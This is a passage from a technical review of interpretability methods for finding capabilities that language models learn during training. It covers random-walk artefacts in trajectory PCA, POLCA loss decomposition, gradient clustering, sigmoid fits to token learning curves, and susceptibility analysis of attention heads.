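Hoogland and colleagues also treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis and say that a turning point alone isn't enough evidence of an important event. But they argue that a plot can look like a Lissajous curve because one stretch of training resembles a random walk and dominates the plot, even though other stretches don't resemble one. To check this, they plotted the first four scores against time, next to those of a simulated random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the models' scores resembled the simulated ones only during parts of training. They compared the plots by eye and didn't match the simulated walk to the models' step sizes.

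Their requirement that all three plots bend around a common centre gives some further protection against counting an artefact as a form. At the midpoint of an ideal random walk, the path has a vertex in the plot of PC2 against PC1, at the bottom of a parabola, and another in the plot of PC3 against PC2. But the path is momentarily straight in the plot of PC3 against PC1, so the midpoint doesn't count as a form. The protection is incomplete because the forms in the transformers met the definition only approximately, and a random walk might sometimes come equally close.

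Comparing several runs on shared axes provides better evidence. In joint trajectory PCA, the scores must be uncorrelated across all the runs combined, but not within each run, so PC2 doesn't have to turn in every run. Among the regression transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained, some went almost straight to memorisation or to ridge regression, while others turned. The projection alone doesn't force that difference. The researchers accept that the shapes in their plots are distorted Lissajous curves but consider the differences between models meaningful.

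The timing of the turns also supports them. About half of the 2,203 checkpoints come after step 49,000, so PC2 would turn around that step in a random walk with equal steps between checkpoints. In the runs that detoured, it turned by about step 14,700 at the latest. Larger early steps would also make a random walk turn sooner, so the early turns alone don't rule one out. The stronger evidence is that the turns came later in runs with more training tasks, even though all the runs had the same checkpoint times, and that they coincided with the lowest loss on new tasks, which is a separate measurement. That loss was lowest at about step 3,300 with 46 tasks and at step 9,200 with 64.

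The two reference formulas also offer some support, because a random walk would be unlikely to approach either one. However, some runs ended near memorisation and others near ridge regression, so a joint PCA was likely to find an axis separating the two even if every run had gone straight to its endpoint. The better evidence is that some runs moved towards ridge regression and then away again, and that the distance in the full function space shows the same pattern. A researcher who had saved only evenly spaced checkpoints might still have interpreted the main components differently, because the curves depended on the spacing.

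### What shared axes can show

Two components explained only 27.5% of the variance in these runs, far below the 76% for a single random walk. But the comparison should be with 24 walks. For two or more independent walks of equal length from the same starting point, a calculation like the earlier one gives PC1 a share of

$$\frac{4/\pi^2}{m/2 - 1/3},$$

where *m* is the number of walks. With 24 walks this is about 3.5%, and with three or more walks PC2 has the same share, so the first two components explain about 7%. The shares are small because independent walks go in different directions and can't share axes. By this standard, 27.5% is high. The transformers probably moved in similar directions, although steps confined to a few directions would also raise the share.

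The same reasoning applies to *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2024), which Carroll and colleagues list among earlier uses of trajectory PCA. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. For one network, a low-dimensional path is weak evidence of anything, because a random walk also appears low-dimensional under PCA. But independent random walks wouldn't follow the same path, so if many image classifiers do, something they have in common must be shaping their paths.

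That common influence need not be a set of capabilities. Classifiers all start with uninformative predictions, and successful ones all end near the correct labels, so they could share much of their path even if they learned to recognise different features. Differences on a small number of images also contribute little to the variance, so a classifier could follow the common path closely and still have an ability that the others lack, or lack one that they have.

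### A null test

A researcher can find out which features of a plot the projection would produce anyway by comparing the run with simulated random walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did something similar for a linear regression model with 10,000 weights. They measured how quickly its steps shrank during training, simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate, and found that the two sets of plots looked very similar. For a table of per-token losses, the test could work like this:

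1. Choose the features to test before looking at the simulations, such as the share of variance in PC2, the time at which PC2 turns, or the number of approximate forms.
2. Calculate the change in the losses between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. These changes are the real steps.
3. Build a simulated walk from the same starting point by multiplying each real step by +1 or −1 at random. This keeps the checkpoint times, the size of every step and the tendency of some tokens to change together, but removes any consistent direction.
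4. Apply the same centring, smoothing and PCA to the simulated walk.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often a simulated walk has a feature at least as extreme as the real one.

Suppose PC2 turns at step 6,000 in the real run. If 400 of the 1,000 simulated walks turn at least as early, the timing isn't evidence of a special event. If only two do, a random walk with these step sizes is a poor explanation. For joint trajectory PCA, the researcher should simulate every run and analyse the simulated runs together, because the axes depend on all the runs.

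A random walk is easy to reject, since the falling loss already shows that training has a direction. A stricter test keeps the part of each step that lies along the straight line from the first checkpoint to the last and randomises the sign of the rest, so that the simulated runs make the same overall progress as the real one. If a turn is still unusual compared with these runs, general progress plus random sideways movement probably doesn't explain it.

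Measurement noise can distort both versions. If the losses jitter around a slowly changing average, part of each step cancels out in the next, but the simulation treats that part as lasting movement. Repeating the test with every fifth checkpoint would show whether the result depends on this noise.

A real sequence of capabilities can also look like the simulations. The model that learns an unrelated skill in every interval would give the same shares and PC-over-time curves as the simple version of its own null test, apart from arbitrary signs. The components would do little to distinguish its skills, but the loss on each group of ten tokens would still drop at a different time.

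## Can capabilities be found by grouping examples that are learned together?

Skills that PCA mixes together may still show up as groups of tokens whose losses drop at the same time. To find these groups, a researcher could treat each column of her table as a learning curve, measure the distance between every pair of curves, and cluster the similar ones. PCA describes all the tokens with a few shared components, whereas clustering can produce many groups, and a small group doesn't have to explain much of the variance to be found.

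However, each token has only one loss curve, and ordinary clustering puts each curve in only one group. This is a problem when a token depends on several skills, or when a model learns several skills at once.

### What the raw curves hide

Suppose a model learns skills A and B after the first checkpoint and skill C after the third. Each skill lowers the loss on the tokens that depend on it, by 2 for A and B and by 0.4 for C.

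| Token | Skills it needs | Loss at checkpoints 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | B | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | A and C | 3, 1, 1, 0.6 |
| 4 | B and C | 3, 1, 1, 0.6 |

Tokens 1 and 2 have nothing in common except their timing, but their curves are identical, so no clustering program can separate them.

Skill C is easy to miss for a different reason. The distance between the curves for tokens 1 and 3 (the square root of the summed squared differences) is only 0.4. A fifth token that needs only A but is always a little harder to predict, with losses of 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, would be 1.0 away from token 1. A clustering program would therefore separate hard tokens from easy ones before it separated the tokens that need C from those that don't. Clustering the changes in loss instead of the losses removes the difference in difficulty. But on real tokens, whose losses fluctuate, a drop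 of 0.4 may still be too small to notice.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* includes an experiment in which each task depends on two skills, computing a parity specific to that task and computing one shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and otherwise 1. A network that can compute only one of the parities can determine the answer half the time and is at chance the rest of the time, so its lowest possible average loss is half a bit. On one task, the loss levelled off near half a bit after the network learned the task-specific parity, then fell sharply when it learned the shared one. A single cluster label for that task can't represent both events.

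### Splitting a token's loss by direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) splits each token's loss into several curves before clustering. Its method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), attributes changes in loss to the directions in which the weights moved. It assumes that learning a skill moves the weights in a characteristic direction. If so, loss on the tokens that need the skill should fall along that direction at the same time, whatever else is happening to their loss.

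1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss has the greatest curvature, and add it to a list. Each new direction must be at right angles to all the earlier ones.
2. For each token, and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, calculate how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction.
3. Add up these changes over training, which gives every token one curve per direction, called its projected loss.
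4. Discard any direction along which the average projected loss rises over the whole run. For each remaining direction, also discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
5. Cluster the remaining curves, one direction at a time.
6. Find when each curve bends most sharply, and check whether the bends in a cluster come after the ordinary loss has levelled off.

The calculation in step 2 approximates the loss with a slope and a curvature:

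$$\mathrm{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t) = \left(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\right)\left(b\cdot\Delta\theta_t\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_t(x,b)\left(b\cdot\Delta\theta_t\right)^2.$$

Here *x* is the token, *b* is a direction of length 1, and Δθₜ is the change in the weights between checkpoints *t* and *t* + 1. The gradient ∇*L* contains the slopes of the token's loss, and λₜ is the curvature of that loss along *b*. Suppose that along *b* the slope is −2, the curvature is 10, and the weights move by 0.1. The contribution is −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15. If movement along another direction raises the loss on the same token by 0.15, the token's ordinary loss doesn't change, which hides the improvement along *b*.

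Calculating λₜ for each token would be too slow, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature for the whole dataset. They got similar results using the slope alone, without this term.

They choose directions of high curvature because they expect these directions to correspond to possible decision boundaries. But training often bounces back and forth along such directions without making progress, as if between the sides of a narrow valley. Step 4 is meant to remove the directions where this happens.

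The method uses a small number of directions (50 in the arithmetic experiment described below, for a model with about 9 million weights), so a token's projected losses need not add up to its real loss. It relies on earlier evidence that most of the movement in training takes place within a small subspace, and it can't detect anything the model learns by moving in other directions. Each direction also stays fixed for the whole run, although Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a real breakthrough might not follow a single direction throughout.

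### Carrying in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the model has to carry a 1 into the tens and into the thousands, but not into the hundreds. They labelled every output digit by its position and whether it received a carry, then tested whether clustering could recover these labels without seeing them.

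The model trained for 10,000 steps, with 5,000 output digits measured every 20 steps according to the main text, or every 5 according to the appendix. The curves were clustered with HDBSCAN, a program that looks for dense groups, leaves out isolated curves, and doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

Clustering the ordinary losses produced two clusters that largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned the positions at different times. They did not separate digits with a carry from those without. With POLCA, the first direction gave a cluster made up almost entirely of thousands digits, and the second gave a cluster in which 90% of the digits had received a carry.

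The table compares the best carry cluster for several kinds of curve. It includes only clusters whose carries are mostly into the tens and hundreds, since carrying into the thousands means predicting 1 instead of 0. The last column gives the share of clusters whose sharpest bend comes after step 1,000, by which time the ordinary loss has levelled off.

| Curves | Share of carries in the best cluster | Share of all carries that this cluster contains | Clusters with a late bend |
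|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 77% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 52% | 96% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 77% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 66% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 74% | 36% |

The 51% for ordinary loss is close to what one would get by ignoring carries. If the digits of the two numbers are random, the tens digit receives a carry 45% of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5% of the time. In a cluster containing every tens and hundreds digit, about 47% of the digits would therefore receive a carry.

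The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because POLCA's result is the best cluster from many directions, while clustering on ordinary loss gives only one set of clusters. But luck can't explain a figure of 97%, because the smallest cluster allowed had 150 digits, and the share of carries in a random group of that size would rarely be more than about eight percentage points from 47%.

More surprisingly, random directions still produced a cluster with 90% carries, so most of the benefit for this skill seems to come from splitting the loss at all, rather than from choosing the directions carefully. Choosing high-curvature directions made a much bigger difference to the number of late bends.

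Whether those late bends are breakthroughs is less clear. For a curve *f*, Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the time *t* that maximises

$$\left[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\right] - \left[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\right],$$

with Δ set to 100 steps. Every curve has such a time, even one that changes slowly throughout, and the definition sets no minimum for the size of the change. For a falling loss, the formula as printed also picks the end of the fall instead of its start. If a projected loss fell steadily from 0 to −1 between steps 900 and 1,100, the formula would give −0.5 at step 900 and +0.5 at step 1,100. The drop would therefore count as late, although half of it happened before step 1,000. Unless the code reverses the sign, the 36% probably includes some drops that began before the ordinary loss levelled off.

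Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this task, where they knew which skills to look for. Someone searching for an unknown capability would have no labels to guide these choices. The researchers also didn't test whether carrying depends on the second direction, for example by undoing the movement along it and checking whether the model stops carrying.

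### Grammar in Wikipedia articles

They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict the text. They tracked 12,600 tokens across checkpoints taken every 200 steps. Clustering the tokens by their ordinary losses gave two clusters, one containing padding (filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length) and the other containing tokens that continue a noun.

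POLCA started with 30 directions and discarded four because the average projected loss increased. To label the clusters, a program tagged each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. A cluster received a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70% of its members at any of these four positions. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one such cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the labels by hand after looking at the ten most typical examples.

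One cluster contained commas after parenthetical phrases, and another contained new or continuing names in foreign languages. Along one direction, when the model improved on appositives (phrases that rename the noun before them), it got worse on similar phrases that weren't appositives, such as items in a list, and vice versa. The improvements were generally larger than the declines. This pattern is more specific than what the average loss would show, and it suggests that the model was learning to tell the two kinds of phrase apart.

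Other clusters are less interesting, such as the repeated line breaks and padding that appear under several directions. The figure of 22 out of 26 is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often random groups of tokens would get a simple label. Some random groups probably would, since nouns and punctuation are so common.

The labels can describe only grammar and nearby words. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that the labels miss many skills people would recognise, and that the directions without a simple label probably contain some of these skills. For example, a cluster of tokens that all require the same arithmetic or factual knowledge might have no part of speech in common.

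Rare capabilities are even harder to find this way. The smallest cluster allowed on Wikipedia was 300 tokens, or 2.4% of the sample. For a capability that affects one token in 10,000, reaching that minimum would take a sample of about three million tokens, unless the researcher added more examples of it or accepted much smaller clusters.

Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question. A direction of high curvature could combine several concepts. Directions that aren't at right angles to each other might separate those concepts better, but the loss would then no longer divide neatly among the directions.

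### Clustering gradients in a finished model

In the best-known earlier attempt to find skills by clustering tokens, Michaud and colleagues (2023) used a fully trained model rather than a training trajectory. They were looking for quanta, the discrete skills they hypothesised. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, adjusting the same weights should affect both predictions, so they grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients.

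1. Select tokens that the model already predicts well.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to the weights, and rescale every gradient to length 1.
3. Measure the angle between each pair of gradients and convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1. Gradients that point the same way score 1, and gradients at right angles score 0.5.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the resulting matrix. This treats the similarities as links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak.

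They used 10,000 tokens, each with a loss below 0.1 nats, and the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They set the number of clusters to 400. They left out the gradients of the input and output embeddings because these might reflect the tokens themselves more than the computation between the two embeddings.

Many of the clusters were coherent. In one, the model had to continue a numbered sequence, though the numbers differed between examples. Most clusters consisted of predictions of the same token, but when Michaud and colleagues read the examples, they found that those in a cluster usually also shared a reason for predicting it. In a model trained on short children's stories, one cluster contained commas after phrases about time, and another contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

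They also excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. Such tokens are common and might have crowded out other skills, and early experiments suggested the method grouped them poorly. As a result, this search was unlikely to find induction, the clearest known example of a skill that language models learn abruptly.

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory by comparing the cluster sizes with a power law. On logarithmic axes, the slope of size against rank was about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the figures are compatible. But on the parity dataset, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. Given that error of 0.3, the agreement on Pythia is weak support for the theory. They described the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

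Gradient clustering could separate tokens 1 and 2 in the example above if skills A and B use different weights, even though the model learned both at once. But it can't show when the model learned either skill, and it still puts each token in a single cluster, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledged was probably unrealistic.

Later, *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) gave each skill its own mathematical function and derived S-shaped learning curves for the skills. With one fitted parameter, these curves matched a network trained on the same kind of parity tasks. POLCA addressed tokens that depend on several skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (September 2026) returned to looking for quanta, this time in a sequence of checkpoints. It studied a transformer that learned to turn numerals into English number names, and used the recovered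 quanta to build a more interpretable model that preserved much of the transformer's behaviour. The rules for naming numbers are well known, so this tests whether the method recovers sensible units, not whether it can find unexpected ones.

### A million learning curves

All these models are small. Wang, Yang and colleagues (June 2026) ran the largest study of individual learning curves so far, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, recorded the loss on held-out tokens at successive checkpoints, and released one million of the resulting curves.

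They fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the loss on each token:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\mathrm{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma\left(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss starts near ℓᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ + Δᵢ and ends near ℓᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ. It is halfway between the two at τᵢ, which Wang and colleagues call the token's learning time, and λᵢ sets how sharp the drop is. Their examples range from tokens the model learned almost at once to tokens it learned near the end of the run. The number of tokens learned at each stage falls over the run, roughly as a power law.

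The model learned tokens in a sensible order. On average, it learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics and factual text, and finally reasoning, questions and answers, and code. It also learned common tokens before rare ones, and it learned tokens that depend on only the last few words earlier than those that need a long context.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the smooth overall loss is the sum of many separate steps. The average of their fitted curves closely matches the real average loss, and they could use the learning times and one shared step shape to reconstruct how fast the loss fell. But several features of the analysis would make learning look stepwise even if it weren't.

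The formula allows only one drop per token. If a token's loss falls in two stages, the fit either captures one of them or blends both into a single wider drop. The fit can also produce a learning time where there was no event. For example, if a token's loss falls in a straight line throughout the run, a very wide sigmoid fits it almost perfectly and gives a learning time near the middle of the run.

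The shared shape is also partly built into the method. Wang and colleagues define the shape of a token's learning event as the rate of change of its fitted sigmoid, and all sigmoids have the same shape apart from their height and width. This makes it much less striking that, as they report, the average shape is nearly identical across seven kinds of data, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. The small variation in height and sharpness is more informative, with every median within about 16% of the overall one.

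The example tokens also may not be typical. To illustrate the full range of learning times, Wang and colleagues divided the run into ten periods and picked five "high-signal" tokens from each, and tokens with a strong signal are the most likely to have a clear drop. They don't report how well the sigmoid fits each of the million tokens. The average fit matches the average loss, but this doesn't show that the sigmoid fits individual tokens well, because their errors may cancel out.

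*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* describes the same kind of data differently. It trained OLMo-2 models, recorded the loss on individual tokens across checkpoints, and found curves that were often noisy and had no obvious common shape. A substantial fraction were close to power laws, which fall steeply at first and then ever more slowly, with no initial plateau. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the two studies used different models and data. A direct test would fit both kinds of curve to each token's loss at some of the checkpoints and compare how well they predict its loss at the rest.

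A smooth power law for the overall loss also doesn't show whether a model learns a series of separate skills. A sum of steps can produce the observed curve, but so can other processes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, showed that the way language models compute probabilities and measure loss can produce a power law without separate skills. This happens when the right answer has a probability close to 1, and the loss then falls as training time to the power −⅓.

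The learning times are better supported than the claim that the curves are step-shaped. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, an earlier study by Chang and colleagues, found that the curves of individual tokens are reproducible from run to run. Wang and colleagues also used learning times to choose training data. They estimated the times with a 290-million-parameter model, then continued its training from step 2,000 with more samples whose tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. So the estimates contain useful information about what a model can learn next, even if many of the curves are gradual.

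Learning times become less reliable for grouping examples late in training. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic expressions of varying length, using two different mixtures of easy and hard problems. The models learned 5,955 of 10,000 test problems during the observed period in both runs. They learned these in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87, but the differences grew for problems learned later. Two problems that seem to be learned at the same time late in one run may be learned at very different times in another, so a group that appears in only one run is weak evidence of a shared skill.

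### Cost and access

Wang and colleagues sorted their tokens by learning time alone and did not divide them into skills. Two unrelated tokens learned at the same time therefore stay together, as they do when one clusters ordinary losses. The methods also differ in what a researcher needs to run them.

| Method | What it needs | Largest model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering ordinary losses | Token losses at many checkpoints | 40 million parameters | Two in each experiment |
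| POLCA | Weights, gradients and curvature at many checkpoints | 40 million parameters | Two or three in each direction shown, from 30 or 50 initial directions |
| Gradient clustering | Gradients from one trained model | Tens of millions of parameters | 400, chosen in advance |
| Sigmoid fits | Token losses at many checkpoints | 1.5 billion parameters for curves over training steps | None, only an order |

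The number of clusters in these experiments is a poor estimate of the number of skills. Michaud and colleagues chose 400 clusters themselves, and POLCA's total depends on the number of directions and the minimum cluster size. The same pattern can also appear under several directions, as the line breaks did.

Gradient clustering took a few hours on one A100 graphics processor, but larger models and more tokens quickly increase the storage and computation it needs. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. At four bytes per entry, the gradients for 10,000 tokens fill about 760 gigabytes for a model with 19 million weights, and would fill 280 terabytes for a model with 7 billion. The number of pairs to compare also grows with the square of the number of tokens.

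POLCA stores only one number per token, checkpoint and direction, but it requires many more gradients than Michaud and colleagues' method. With a measurement every 20 steps, the addition experiment needed 2.5 million gradients, 250 times as many as they used. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main obstacles to using larger models are the computing demands of the curvature calculations and the need for frequent checkpoints. Random directions would avoid the curvature calculations, but they revealed few late bends.

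The study of the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 133 days of A100 time, including training. The full project, which also varied the amount of data and the model size, used 1,178 days. A developer who already has the checkpoints would only need to run each one on the probe set and fit the curves.

The researcher with 100 checkpoints and 1,000 tokens could cluster her ordinary losses in seconds. POLCA would require 100,000 gradients, which is manageable for a small model. But her checkpoints are 500 steps apart, and the slope at one checkpoint may poorly predict how the loss changes before the next. She would have to train the model again and save it more often.

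An outside auditor without the model's weights could still cluster ordinary losses and fit sigmoids if the developer supplied the loss on each token at each checkpoint. The auditor could not use POLCA, gradient clustering, or clustering by susceptibilities, which measure how parts of the model respond to small changes in the data.

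## What do measurements inside the model add?

The loss on a token doesn't show which part of the model makes the prediction, so a table of losses could look much the same for models that use different attention heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports on four training runs of the small language model from Hoogland and colleagues' study, each with a different random seed. Induction heads formed in the second layer every time, but which heads they were varied. Counting from 0, they were heads 6 and 7 in the first run, head 0 in the second, head 6 in the third, and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth.

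The most direct way to find out what a head does is to switch it off (ablation) and see which predictions get worse. But *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that later layers sometimes make up for the missing head and hide its effect. The paper introduces a different measurement, the susceptibility, which is based on small changes to a component's weights.

### How a component responds to data

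A susceptibility measures how strongly a chosen component, such as one attention head, responds to a small change in the data distribution. Baker and colleagues start from a checkpoint's weights *w*\* and let only that head's weights vary. They then record how much the average loss *L* rises:

$$\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*),$$

where *C* stands for the head. Now suppose the training data contained token *y* after context *x* slightly more often. Weights that predict *y* well would become more probable, and the average of φ over the probable weights would shift. The susceptibility is the rate of this shift as the extra share *h* grows from zero, divided by *n*β, the same factor as in the LLC estimate.

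Nobody has to change the data to calculate it. With the extra share, the loss becomes (1 − *h*)*L* + *h*ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on *y* after *x*. The Langevin sampler from the LLC estimates visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−*n*β × loss), apart from the pull towards *w*\*. A small *h* therefore makes weights rarer in proportion to *n*β(ℓ − *L*), and the effect on the average of φ works out as a covariance over samples from the original distribution:

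$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right].$$

Suppose the sampler visits three settings of a head's weights, which raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. At these settings, the loss on token A is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 above the average loss, and the loss on token B is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 above it. The covariance with the overall loss is 0.0013 for A and −0.0013 for B, so the susceptibilities are −0.0013 and 0.0013. Changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make the prediction of A worse, so the head probably helps to predict A, which Baker and colleagues call expression. The same changes improve the prediction of B, so the head seems to make B harder to predict, which they call suppression.

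A small positive susceptibility may mean only that the head helps with a token less than with most others. If changing the head left the loss on a token unchanged, that loss would still fall relative to the average, and the susceptibility in this example would be about 0.00007.

The estimates also depend on the sampler. Baker and colleagues call this their main limitation, because successive samples are correlated and the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

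### Reading a response matrix

A response matrix has one row per token and one column per component. The made-up example below has four tokens and four heads, and each column already has a mean of zero.

| Token | Induction head 1 | Induction head 2 | Other head 1 | Other head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a word | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Space | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| End of a word | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
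| Repeat of an earlier name | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PC1 explains 89% of the variance and loads equally on all four heads. It separates the tokens that every head expresses from those that every head suppresses. PC2 explains the remaining 11%. It loads positively on the induction heads and negatively on the others, and it contrasts word endings with repeated names.

The induction heads' values for the repeated name are both positive, so someone who read only those values might conclude that the heads suppress it. Comparing them with the values of the other two heads reveals the induction heads' role. Baker and colleagues found something similar in real data. On patent texts, repeated sequences shifted the susceptibilities of one induction head in the positive direction, though less than those of most other heads in its layer.

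The rows can also be whole datasets instead of tokens, in which case each value is an average. At the end of training, one first-layer head had a susceptibility of 0.016 to code from GitHub and another had −0.040. Baker and colleagues traced part of the difference to spaces, which are common in code and which the second head expresses more strongly. The first head's susceptibility to general web text was only −0.0013, but this value came from large positive and negative contributions that almost cancelled. A head with a susceptibility near zero can therefore still be sensitive to the data.

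Averaging over all occurrences of a token can mislead in the same way. In scientific papers, the first head had positive susceptibilities to "to" when it was an ordinary word and negative ones when it was part of a typesetting command.

### Separating induction heads from the rest

Baker and colleagues applied PCA to the response matrices of the 3-million-parameter model at the end of training, using 20,000 tokens from each of several sources, including code, court opinions and patents. They analysed the eight heads in each layer separately.

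The researchers could compare their results with earlier work on this model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had identified previous-token and induction heads from their attention patterns. They called most of the others multigram heads because ablating them mainly damaged the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of typically three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps.

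PC1 explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It had similar loadings on all the heads and separated word starts and spaces from word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets. Baker and colleagues interpret it as the model's division of text into words. Hoogland and colleagues found a similar division between new and continued words in PC1 of this model's outputs, so the dominant pattern is similar in two quite different measurements.

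PC2 explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it picked out the induction circuit. In the second layer, the two induction heads had positive loadings and the six multigram heads had negative ones. Random signs would separate the two groups about once in 128 tries. In the first layer, the positive loadings were on the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token. PC2 also picked out the induction circuit in the other three seeds, even though different heads formed it.

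PC3 was less clear. Its positive loadings included three heads that respond to matching brackets, but also one that seems to specialise in phrases such as verb-particle combinations.

The PCA did not use the head labels, so the match on PC2 is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about mechanisms. In the cases that Baker and colleagues checked, susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the loss on each token or with the effect of ablation. Noise wouldn't have separated the heads by type in four runs, so these low correlations don't mean the measurements were mostly noise. The evidence is still narrow, because much of it comes from overlapping teams at Timaeus, a research organisation, who studied a single small architecture.

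### Heads that develop together

These matrices describe the finished model. As a check, Baker and colleagues applied joint trajectory PCA to susceptibilities from 29 checkpoints. Each column was a head, and each row was one dataset at one checkpoint. The first three components explained 86%, 11% and 1.6% of the variance. PC1 again loaded on every head. PC2 had large negative loadings on the six multigram heads, and PC3 on the two induction heads.

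The trajectories for all the datasets came from the same training run, so they aren't independent evidence about when anything happened. The PC-over-time curves could also have the shapes PCA would produce from a random walk. But a random walk wouldn't explain why heads with the same role have similar loadings.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of each attention head over training, allowing only that head's weights to vary. They then grouped the resulting curves, one per head, with a standard clustering program, and the groups matched the types of head. The curves started out alike and gradually diverged. In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more sequences ended with higher values than heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching.

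They could also distinguish two heads of the same type. The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on the training data, but one had a much higher LLC on code. When Wang, Hoogland and colleagues ablated each head, the predictions that worsened most without that one involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without the other. A researcher who saw only that the model had become better at repeating sequences would have no reason to suspect that it had two specialised heads.

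### Drawing the tokens as a map

Wang, Baker and colleagues studied how the response matrix changed during training. They measured the susceptibilities of all 16 heads on 260,000 tokens, which made each token a point in 16 dimensions. They then plotted the points with UMAP.

UMAP represents high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. It finds each point's nearest neighbours and then looks for an arrangement that keeps those neighbours close together. The result can reveal small groups that PCA leaves mixed together, but distances between widely separated groups are unreliable, and the points look about equally dense everywhere even if they aren't. Using too few neighbours can also create false clusters. Unlike PCA, UMAP has no loadings to show which columns produced a shape.

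The researchers mapped the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, colouring each by type, such as word starts, word endings, numbers, or the last token of a repeated sequence. At the end of training, the points formed a long, thin body with coloured stripes, which the researchers named the rainbow serpent. It was long and thin because PC1 still explained 95% of the variance. The body ran from tokens that most heads expressed to tokens that most heads suppressed.

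The induction circuit appeared as a thickening of the body. At step 9,000, repeated sequences were still mixed with other tokens. By step 17,500, they had moved to one side, with word endings on the opposite side. PC2's share of the variance among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between these steps, so the thickening wasn't only an artefact of UMAP. The timing also fits Hoogland and colleagues' finding that the induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

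The average susceptibilities for repeated sequences began to rise earlier, slowly from around step 2,000 and then quickly from shortly before step 10,000. A researcher with only the maps would have seen the separation but could have missed the long period of change before it.

### The spacing fin

After induction, the most obvious change in the maps involved spacing tokens, which include spaces, tabs and line breaks. They started out scattered along the body, but by step 9,000 a group of them had separated from it. By step 17,500 this group had rejoined the body at one end, and by the end of training it formed a fin.

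The tokens in the fin mostly follow other spacing tokens, as in the indentation of computer code. Tokens further out along the fin follow more spacing tokens on average, and some near the edge follow hundreds. Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that the model probably develops some way to distinguish and count spacing tokens. Nobody had noticed this structure in earlier studies of the model, even though it was one of the largest visible changes.

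They checked the fin in several ways:

- They redrew the maps with the number of neighbours ranging from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and ignored anything that didn't appear in every version.
- They varied how tightly UMAP could pack the points, which made little difference.
- They averaged the susceptibilities of spacing tokens according to the number of preceding ones. The averages changed as that number grew, which doesn't depend on UMAP.
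- They repeated the analysis on three more seeds. All four had a fin at the end, but the group broke away from the body only in seeds 1 and 2.

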